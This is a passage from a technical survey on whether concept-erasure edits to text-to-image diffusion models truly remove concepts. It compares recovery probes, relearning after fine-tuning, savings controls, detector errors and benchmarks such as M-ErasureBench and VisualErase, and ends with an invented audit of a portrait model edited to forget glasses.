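| Edit | Celebrities before | Celebrities after | Objects before | Objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
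| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

EraseDiff gives the clearest results because its models drew almost none of the erased concepts before fine-tuning. SalUn's object result means little because the edited model still drew most of the objects. Relearning was weaker for the character Iron Man, who appeared in at most 36.7% of images after fine-tuning. In some cases, relearning took little training. After 20 steps of fine-tuning, MACE models edited to forget ten celebrities produced images in which the detector recognised them 12% of the time.

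These results are stronger evidence that the model retained the concepts than a recovery from example pictures would be. A model cannot learn a particular actor's face from portraits of ten other people, or the look of a car from pictures of trout and roses, so most of the information must already have been in the edited weights. A model that had never learned the concepts would almost certainly not start drawing them after the same training, so the missing control matters less here. The low rates for UCE also show that fine-tuning alone did not make the detectors report the concepts.

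The tester should also run the detector on the fine-tuning pictures, in case any of them contains the removed concept, such as a car in the background of a picture of roses, and measure how well the model draws unrelated concepts before and after. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* applies a similar check to language models. Training on mathematics problems raised scores on a test of supposedly unlearned knowledge for five of six methods. For one method, general knowledge scores rose too, which suggests that the training had partly repaired a damaged model. If an image model got better at drawing churches and everything else together, the churches would still have come from its weights, but its earlier failure to draw them would look more like general damage than selective suppression.

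UCE's resistance to fine-tuning is not good evidence that it removed the concepts. Pictures of trout provide little training signal to change how the model responds to the word "car". Textual inversion often recovers erased objects from UCE models, so a model can retain the visual knowledge even when the original word no longer produces the object. The location of the edit can't fully explain UCE's resistance, since ESD also changed mainly cross-attention in the celebrity test and its effect almost disappeared.

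Suriyakumar and colleagues also report that fine-tuned models sometimes drew an erased object when prompted for something else, such as a car in response to "airplane". This happened in less than 0.8% of cases for every method, so detector errors could account for much of it.

### Why unrelated training can undo an edit

An image model uses many of the same weights to draw different things. If an edit changed a shared weight to make images of cars worse, and the old value was also better for drawing trout, training on trout may move the weight back and improve the cars too.

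*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tests this idea in small networks that learn logical clauses. It compares the weight change that erased a clause with the later change from fine-tuning on other clauses. For example, if erasure moves two weights from (5, 2) to (3, 2), fine-tuning that moves them to (4.5, 2) directly reverses most of the erasure, while fine-tuning that moves them to (3, 3.5) changes them in an unrelated direction. In every setting tested, nearly all of the fine-tuning change was parallel to the erasure change, which fits reversal much better than chance movement.

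Making the same measurement on a diffusion model would show whether the mechanism also occurs in a much larger network. This requires only the original, edited and fine-tuned weights, so there is no need to train a reference model.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a linear model that predicts noise by multiplying the noisy image by a matrix W. They assume that erasure has removed every component of W in the concept's subspace C, and derive a lower bound for the fine-tuning gradient in that subspace:

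size of the gradient in C ≥ 2 √(1 − aₜ) √γ.

Here aₜ is again the share of the variance that comes from the picture, and γ measures the overlap between C and the directions in the fine-tuning data. The paper concludes that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. However, γ is the smallest overlap across all the fine-tuning directions, so a single direction with no overlap makes the bound zero, even if others overlap strongly.

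The assumption about W would also hold for a model that had never learned the concept. The bound therefore gives a reason for fine-tuning to change weights in that subspace, but not for those changes to rebuild the particular face that an edit erased. The small-network experiment comes closer to explaining this because it compares the changes with the original edit.

### Training on another generator's pictures

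The fine-tuning pictures could also help reverse an edit. If the original Stable Diffusion generated them, its weights already fit them well, so training on them might pull the edited weights back towards the original ones, even when no picture shows the erased concept.

In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) avoided this by generating the training pictures with a different model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to forget Van Gogh's style or golf balls, then fine-tuned it in ten stages. They counted a concept as revived when a classifier found it in at least 30% of images and its CLIP score came close to the original model's.

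| Edit | Van Gogh | Golf ball |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | revived at stage 6 | revived at stage 1 |
| ESD-x | no revival | revived at stage 4 |
| UCE | no revival | edit had failed |
| Receler | no revival | no revival |

Fine-tuning reversed three of the seven successful edits, so resurgence can occur without pictures from the original model. The quickest recovery was in the ESD-u model, where golf balls returned after about 50 pictures, but the early stages used the subjects closest in meaning to the erased concept.

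The cutoff also counts some smaller increases as "no revival". For example, the classifier's rate for Van Gogh's style rose from about 5% to 19% in the model erased with ESD-x and from 11% to 24% in the one erased with UCE.

Aladawi and colleagues also propose a short extra training step to make edits last. It finds the directions in the weights that matter for visually similar concepts, such as pearls and ping-pong balls for a golf ball, and removes them from its updates. For Van Gogh after ESD-u, this lowered the highest rate during later fine-tuning from 71.4% to 28.6%, just under the cutoff. For golf balls, it delayed revival from stage 1 to stage 4. That delay may be useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the model knows less about golf balls.

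### When a few pictures are enough to teach the concept

When the training pictures do contain the concept, the main objection is that a capable model may be learning it for the first time. People use DreamBooth to add their own pets and faces to image generators that have never seen them. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) proposes restoring an erased concept from a few images and treats rapid recovery as a sign that unlearning is unreliable. Supporting that inference requires an estimate of how quickly the same kind of model learns the concept when it has never seen it before.

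*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) shows how fast relearning can be. It gives six edited models the same LoRA training on Van Gogh's style. The training runs for 100 steps, each using one picture from a set of 2,000 generated by the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before training, the style appeared in 1% of images from the model edited with CeFlune, the paper's own erasure method. That rose to 93.5% after 50 steps and 100% after 100. The paper says easy restoration could be useful if the reason for an erasure later changes, while *Memory Self-Regeneration* would treat it as a failure.

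LoRA can also add a lot of information. The matrices in this experiment contain about 800,000 trainable numbers, roughly a thousand times as many as a textual-inversion vector. They could encode much of what the pictures have in common, even in a model that contained nothing about Van Gogh, as happened with the photograph-only model in *Opt-In Art*. Successful LoRA relearning of this style is therefore weak evidence that an edited model had kept any of it.

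Slow relearning is ambiguous too. AdvUnlearn's model rose from 8% to only 27.5% in the same 100 steps, while the four other models reached 81.5% to 98.5%. AdvUnlearn may have removed more of the style, or it may have left an obstacle that LoRA could not quickly overcome. If the edit was in the text encoder, for example, training only the U-Net's attention layers would leave it in place. TINA+ also recovered the style from an AdvUnlearn model, so slow relearning from the name doesn't show that the visual knowledge is gone.

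### Measuring savings against a control

The control is to give the same training to a model that never had the concept. Ideally this is the reference model. Both models should receive the same pictures in the same order, with the same learning rate and the same trainable layers. The tester chooses a target recovery rate beforehand and counts the steps that each model needs to reach it. Then

savings = 1 − (steps for the edited model ÷ steps for the control).

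The idea of savings comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory research in the 1880s, when he measured how much faster he could relearn lists of syllables that he could no longer recite. Savings of 0.8 mean that the edited model needed only a fifth as many steps as the control. Zero means it learned no faster than a model learning the concept for the first time, and a negative value means it learned more slowly.

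In an invented example, a tester takes a model edited to forget churches, trains it on 30 photographs of churches, and compares it with two possible controls.

| Training steps | Edited model | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 35% | 5% | 33% |
| 100 | 70% | 15% | 70% |
| 200 | 85% | 40% | 86% |
| 400 | 90% | 70% | 91% |

The edited model needs 100 steps to reach a target of 70%. Control A needs 400, so the savings are 0.75, and the tester would conclude that the edited model had kept much of what it had learned about churches. If the tester uses control B instead, the savings are zero, and the same recovery curve gives no evidence that the edited model had kept anything.

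The controls might differ because A's training data had few buildings of any kind, while B's had thousands of castles and town halls. If the edited model's original training data also included those buildings, B is the fairer comparison. Almost any edited model will seem to have retained the concept if the control is weak in general.

Zero savings would not prove removal. If an edit steers the model away from churches, the first fine-tuning steps may only undo that steering, which could cancel the advantage of any retained knowledge. A badly damaged model may also learn everything slowly. Testers can check for general slowness by teaching both models an unrelated new object. If the edited model needs twice as many steps as the control for the new object but the same number for churches, it probably retains some advantage on churches.

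The choice of target also matters because two learning curves can cross, so testers should report savings at several recovery rates. They should also repeat the training with different random seeds. If they generate test images only every 50 steps, they can't distinguish a model that needs 55 steps from one that needs 95.

### Which studies ran the control

Mandal and Gottwald's relearning test on VAEs came closest to this design. It divided each unlearned model's improvement by the reference's. If improvement is roughly proportional to the number of steps, and the models start from similar rates, a ratio of r corresponds to savings of 1 − 1/r. Under these assumptions, their results for faces give savings of about 0.25 to 0.35. On digits, Moon and colleagues' method gives savings of about −2.8, so that model would need almost four times as many steps as the reference.

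*Opt-In Art* provides part of the control for diffusion models, but it doesn't put an edited model of the same design through the same training, so savings can't be calculated from its results.

The first version of Liu and Zhang's study compares its retrained models with the original, which had already learned every concept. The LoRA experiment on Van Gogh compares six edited models with one another. The differences between them show which edits are easier to reverse under one training recipe, but all six could have retained the style, or all six could be learning it mostly from the training pictures.

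Suriyakumar et al. and Aladawi et al. compare edited models before and after fine-tuning on unrelated data, but they also don't include a reference model that never had the concept. In their experiments, a reference model would mainly guard against detector errors and stray examples of the concept in the training pictures. In experiments that use personalisation or LoRA training on the concept itself, comparison with a reference model could reverse the conclusion.

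## What to conclude when the tests disagree

An edit can pass one probe and fail another. Gradient ascent and STEREO, which both hold up well against text searches, show how much the results can differ. Every row of the table except the last comes from Lu and colleagues, who used the same ten objects for every probe. The last row averages results over the four of those objects that *TINA+* covers.

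| Probe | Gradient ascent | STEREO | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 0.6% | 0.0% | 10 |
| Prompt search | 6.5% | 3.7% | 10 |
| Textual inversion | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10 |
| Inpainting, whole picture | 61.7% | 63.8% | 10 |
| Completion after 10 steps | 3.2% | 21.2% | 10 |
| Added noise | 2.7% | 1.1% | 10 |
| Classifier steering | 3.7% | 5.8% | 10 |
| TINA+ | not tested | 72.5% | 4 of the 10 |

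The rows don't rank the probes from weak to strong, partly because the inpainting rates include whatever the classifier could infer from the untouched surroundings, and the noise probe kept the best of many attempts. But the choice of objects doesn't explain the jump in the last row, because a prompt search on the same four objects recovered them from STEREO in only 6% of cases. STEREO does better against prompt searches and added noise, while gradient ascent does better against textual inversion and completion, so neither edit is better overall.

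### Different routes to the same picture

Tests disagree partly because an edit can block one route to a concept and leave another open. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven probes on models edited to forget Van Gogh's style. On the model edited with AdvUnlearn, five prompt searches recovered the style in at most 2% of cases. Textual inversion, which uses freely chosen vectors instead of real words, recovered it in 44%, and TINA+, which uses no prompt, in 68%. On the unedited model, those two probes reached 60% and 76%. AdvUnlearn therefore blocked nearly every string of real words that the searches tried, but it was much less effective against textual inversion and had little effect on TINA+.

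These results are compatible. Someone who runs the model as a hosted service may care only about the 2%, but all three figures matter if the weights are published.

Probes can disagree even when they have the same access. When Shi and colleagues replaced SAE-Audit's way of choosing features with one adapted from SAeUron, the average recovery rate fell from 40% to 35%, but the rate rose in 23 of the 67 combinations of concept and edit.

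### How much information the probe supplies

Probes also differ in how much information about the concept they give the model. The table lists them roughly from least to most.

| Probe | What it supplies about the concept |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Its name or a description |
| Prompt search | A short string of words, chosen after many trials |
| Textual inversion | Example images, compressed into one word vector |
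| Inpainting or completion | Part of a picture, or an unfinished latent from the original model |
| Diffusion inversion | A whole picture, converted to starting noise |
| Classifier steering | Corrections at every step from a classifier trained on examples |
| Activation injection | The original model's internal signal for the concept |
| Fine-tuning on the concept | Example images, with many weights free to change |

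The order is approximate. A starting-noise vector contains far more numbers than a word vector, but it should look much like random noise if inversion works as intended.

When a probe near the top of the table recovers the concept, that is stronger evidence that the edited model retained it, because the probe could have supplied little of it. For example, a church drawn from a plain description must have come mostly from the model's weights, while one drawn after few-shot training, as in *Erased or Dormant?*, might have come more from the training pictures. A failure by a probe near the bottom is stronger evidence that the concept is gone, provided that the same probe works on the original model.

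A probe's place in the table depends on how much information it supplies about the concept, not on how much it changes the model. Fine-tuning on pictures of trout and roses alters the weights but supplies almost no information about cars, so as a test for cars it belongs near the top, well above activation injection, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### Subtracting the false recoveries

The same recovery rate can mean different things under two probes if one of them often succeeds without any knowledge of the concept. Let r be the recovery rate on the edited model and f the rate on a control that never learned the concept. If retained knowledge produces a recovery in a share k of cases, and false recoveries occur at rate f in the rest, then

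r = k + (1 − k)f, so k = (r − f) / (1 − f).

The original TINA method recovered Van Gogh's style from an ESD model in 70% of cases and from an untrained network in 60%, which gives k = 25%. A probe with a 27% recovery rate and a 2% false-recovery rate would give almost the same k. The formula assumes that false recoveries are as common in the edited model as in the control. An untrained network is too different from an edited one to justify that assumption, so the 25% is only an illustration.

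Detectors also add false recoveries. After Xiang and colleagues used VisualErase to remove a celebrity, three prompt searches produced eight apparent successes in 150 attempts. The researchers looked at all eight pictures and found no recognisable likeness.

Changing the detector can also change a result far more than changing the edit. *TINA+* gives a 97.5% recovery rate for nudity in a STEREO model. The detector had often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. When Xiang and colleagues replaced it, the rate was 47.5%, compared with 42.4% for the unedited model.

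### When a damaged model passes

A model can fail to draw a church because the edit has damaged its ability to draw anything, and the two edits that do best on most of the probes also do the most harm to unrelated concepts. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, accuracy on those concepts was 52.2% after gradient ascent and 52.8% after STEREO, compared with 75.0% after UCE. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for side effects called EraseBench, concludes more generally that current methods don't preserve a model's quality well enough.

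Evenly spread damage can't explain the whole result, because it would leave the erased objects recognisable in about half the images, and they were recognisable in only 0.6%. Dividing each recovery rate by the accuracy on unrelated concepts roughly corrects for damage. For completion after 10 steps, the corrected rates are 6% for gradient ascent, 40% for STEREO and 83% for UCE. The gaps are still wide, so damage of this kind explains only a small part of them.

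But the damage is usually uneven. Edits tend to do more harm to things that resemble the erased concept, so a model that has become bad at stonework and towers will do worse on churches than on parachutes. Some probes also need several abilities at once. If a probe needs two, and each is at 70% of its normal level, it may succeed only half as often as normal.

A damage-matched control would help distinguish forgetting from general damage. The tester randomly changes the unedited model's weights until its accuracy on unrelated objects falls to about 52%, without trying to make it forget churches. If textual inversion can't recover a church from this model either, the same failure after gradient ascent is poor evidence of forgetting. If textual inversion works well on the control, general damage becomes a much less likely explanation for that failure.

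### M-ErasureBench and its missing control

Weng and colleagues designed M-ErasureBench to compare probes under common conditions. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler to make it forget ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and used 150 prompt-and-seed combinations per class. The benchmark covers text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents (the starting noise found by diffusion inversion).

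Weng and colleagues search for embeddings and latents on the edited model when testers have its weights. Otherwise, they search on the original model and transfer the results to the edited one. The table gives average recovery rates. When the prompt named the object, the original model drew it in 96.1% of images.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
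| Embedding, with the edited weights | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding, without them | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding, without them, from noisy examples | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Inverted latent, with the edited weights | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent, without them | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

Learned embeddings work much better with access to the edited weights. Even without that access, adding slight noise to the example images before the search raised the recovery rate for ESD from 41.2% to 74.0%. A method can also resist one test and still fail another. Receler had resisted the prompt search, but an embedding learned on the edited weights raised its recovery rate to 56.0%.

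The inversion rates in the table, all obtained with an empty prompt, do not by themselves show that the edited models remember anything, even though rates of 93% to 95% look like the worst failures. Weng and colleagues report no negative control for them, neither an untrained network nor a model trained without the concept. They used ordinary DDIM inversion, which in *TINA+* "recovered" concepts from an untrained network in 48% and 86% of cases. Those figures come from other pictures and detectors, so one can't simply subtract them from the rates in the table.

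Other results from the benchmark suggest that the inversion rate depends heavily on technical details. When Weng and colleagues tested the same edited models but computed the noise with Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, the rate for ESD rose from 57.3% to 89.9%, while the rate for UCE fell from 95.2% to 78.1%. They describe the rates as consistently higher with the mismatched version, 1.5, but the rate for UCE was lower.

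A low inversion rate can also be misleading. Weng and colleagues propose a defence called IRECE, which acts only during sampling. At one early step, it uses attention maps to find the part of the picture where the concept is forming and replaces that part with random noise. IRECE cut the inversion rate of a model erased with ESD from 92.9% to 35.1%, but it left the weights unchanged, so the drop did not come from forgetting. Anyone with the weights could run the model without IRECE.

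### Training a model to pass the test

VisualErase, published in October 2026, is an attempt to make a model that resists inversion as well as text searches. Five of its six authors also worked on TINA+. The method starts with pairs of pictures, one showing the concept and the other an edited copy without it. It pairs a picture in Van Gogh's style with a realistic version of the same scene, and a celebrity portrait with a copy that has an invented face.

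Let z₁ be the latent of the picture with the concept and z₂ the latent of its copy. Training adds noise n to z₁ to get zₜ, and then asks which noise prediction e would make the sampler's estimate of the finished latent equal to z₂. The answer is

e = (zₜ − √aₜ z₂) / √(1 − aₜ) = n + √(aₜ / (1 − aₜ)) (z₁ − z₂),

where aₜ is again the share of the variance that comes from the picture. The model has to predict the real noise plus the difference between the two pictures. In effect, it learns to treat Van Gogh's brushwork as more noise to remove. Xiang and colleagues train both the prompted and unprompted predictions towards this target, and add a penalty that keeps the model's predictions for the copies close to the original model's.

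| Test | Unedited | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, name | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Van Gogh, textual inversion | 60% | 4% | 0% |
| Van Gogh, TINA+ | 76% | 46% | 0% |
| Celebrity, textual inversion | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Celebrity, TINA+ | 100% | 94% | 6% |

Severe general damage is an unlikely explanation. On everyday captions, the Van Gogh model's Fréchet Inception distance was 14.7, close to the unedited model's 14.0 and better than STEREO's 15.8. A more relevant check would be whether the model can still imitate other painters, which these scores barely measure.

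VisualErase is an advance over edits that cut only the link from words to pictures, but its 0% recovery rate under TINA+ is weaker evidence of removal than it seems. TINA+ relies on the unprompted prediction for pictures of the concept, which is the prediction VisualErase trains. When Xiang and colleagues trained only the prompted prediction, TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases, compared with 2% when they trained only the unprompted one.

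Xiang and colleagues did not train on the output of any attack, so the model hasn't simply memorised the test. Still, they chose what to train based on earlier results with TINA+, and tests with TINA+ and a prompt search supported their choice of layers. Training only the keys and values in cross-attention left TINA+ at 46%, and training only self-attention left the prompt search at 6%. Training all the attention layers brought both to zero, and they used that version in the final comparison, which includes the same two probes.

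A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose one edit in ten truly removes its concept, and those edits pass every probe. Suppose also that an edit that only suppresses its concept has a 20% chance of passing a probe its developers did not have in mind, but a 90% chance of passing one they designed it to resist. After a pass on the unforeseen probe, the chance of removal rises from 10% to

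0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%.

After a pass on the probe that shaped the training, it rises only to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 11%.

The percentages are invented, but STEREO and Receler fit the pattern. Both resist the kind of text search their developers trained them against but do much worse under probes that use other inputs.

The training target gives another reason for doubt. To turn a Van Gogh into a realistic scene, the network has to respond to his brushwork differently from other textures. A model trained without his paintings would not have learned to do this, and TINA+ might well reproduce some of the paintings from such a model. If TINA+ recovered the style from this reference model in 30% of cases, a rate of 0% after VisualErase would point to active avoidance.

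None of the seven probes changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning the VisualErase model on unrelated pictures would be a useful next test, because the method does not train the model to resist fine-tuning and the pictures would contain no information about Van Gogh.

### An audit of a model edited to forget glasses

Suppose a company has edited a text-to-image portrait model to forget glasses and wants to publish the weights. The company says the model no longer knows how to draw glasses. An auditor first has to turn this into a claim that results could contradict, such as "Under each of six listed probes, the edited model draws glasses at most five percentage points more often than a reference model." Before seeing any results, the auditor also decides that sunglasses count as glasses and goggles do not.

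Anyone will be able to download the weights, so the auditor needs the edited model, the original and the reference. The portrait model is small enough for the company to train a reference from scratch on the same photographs, except those that show glasses. This excludes many older people, so the company also drops some younger faces to keep the mix of ages the same.

The six probes supply different amounts of information:

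- prompts that name or describe glasses;
- textual inversion from 30 photographs;
- TINA+ on photographs of people wearing glasses;
- fine-tuning on faces without glasses;
- fine-tuning on 30 photographs of people with glasses;
- completion of portraits that the original model began.

The auditor doesn't tell the company about the completion probe until the edit is final, so that the developers can't train against it.

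The auditor runs textual inversion on all three models with the same search budget, 3,000 steps from each of five starting points, and counts every image instead of keeping only the best. If the edited and reference models both draw glasses in about 5% of images, 400 independent images from each will usually be enough to show that the gap is below five percentage points. If both rates are near 50%, it takes about 2,000 from each. Images made with the same learned vector are not fully independent, so the auditor also compares the five runs with one another.

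To check the detector, two people label 300 images from each model without knowing which model made them. The auditor then estimates the miss and false-alarm rates separately for each model and for young and old faces. Dark patches around the eyes need particular attention because a detector could mistake them for sunglasses. Mandal and Gottwald saw such patches after removing glasses from a face generator. The auditor also measures how well the edited model draws hats and earrings, to see whether the edit damaged its ability to draw other things.

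The next table gives invented results and the conclusion each would permit. The percentages are the share of images with glasses, corrected for detector errors.

| Probe | Original | Edited | Reference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 85% | 30% | 4% | The edit fails even to suppress glasses in ordinary use |
| Textual inversion | 80% | 45% | 6% | The edited model still has knowledge of glasses |
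| Textual inversion | 80% | 45% | 43% | The probe can produce glasses without that knowledge, so there is no clear sign that the model kept it |
| Textual inversion | 12% | 3% | 3% | The probe is too weak to support a conclusion |
| Completion | 80% | 5% | 6% | This probe found no retained knowledge, provided that hats and earrings are intact |
| Completion | 80% | 5% | 30% | The model avoids glasses or is damaged, and does not match the reference |

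If the edited model also draws hats and earrings badly, a low rate for glasses is inconclusive, however the reference model performs. When the test fine-tunes both models on photographs with glasses, the auditor compares how many steps each one needs, because both may eventually learn to draw glasses.

One well-controlled excess is enough to reject the company's claim, even if the other five probes find nothing, because the claim covers every listed probe. The auditor therefore shouldn't average the six results. But if each probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm, six independent probes have a 26% chance of at least one, so the auditor should repeat any positive result with new photographs and random seeds before rejecting the claim.

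Suppose only one excess remains after this check. After fine-tuning on faces without glasses, the edited model draws glasses in 40% of images and the reference in 3%. The company could still offer the model as a hosted service and say that it suppresses glasses under the prompts tested, but it could not publish the weights with the claim that the model has forgotten glasses.
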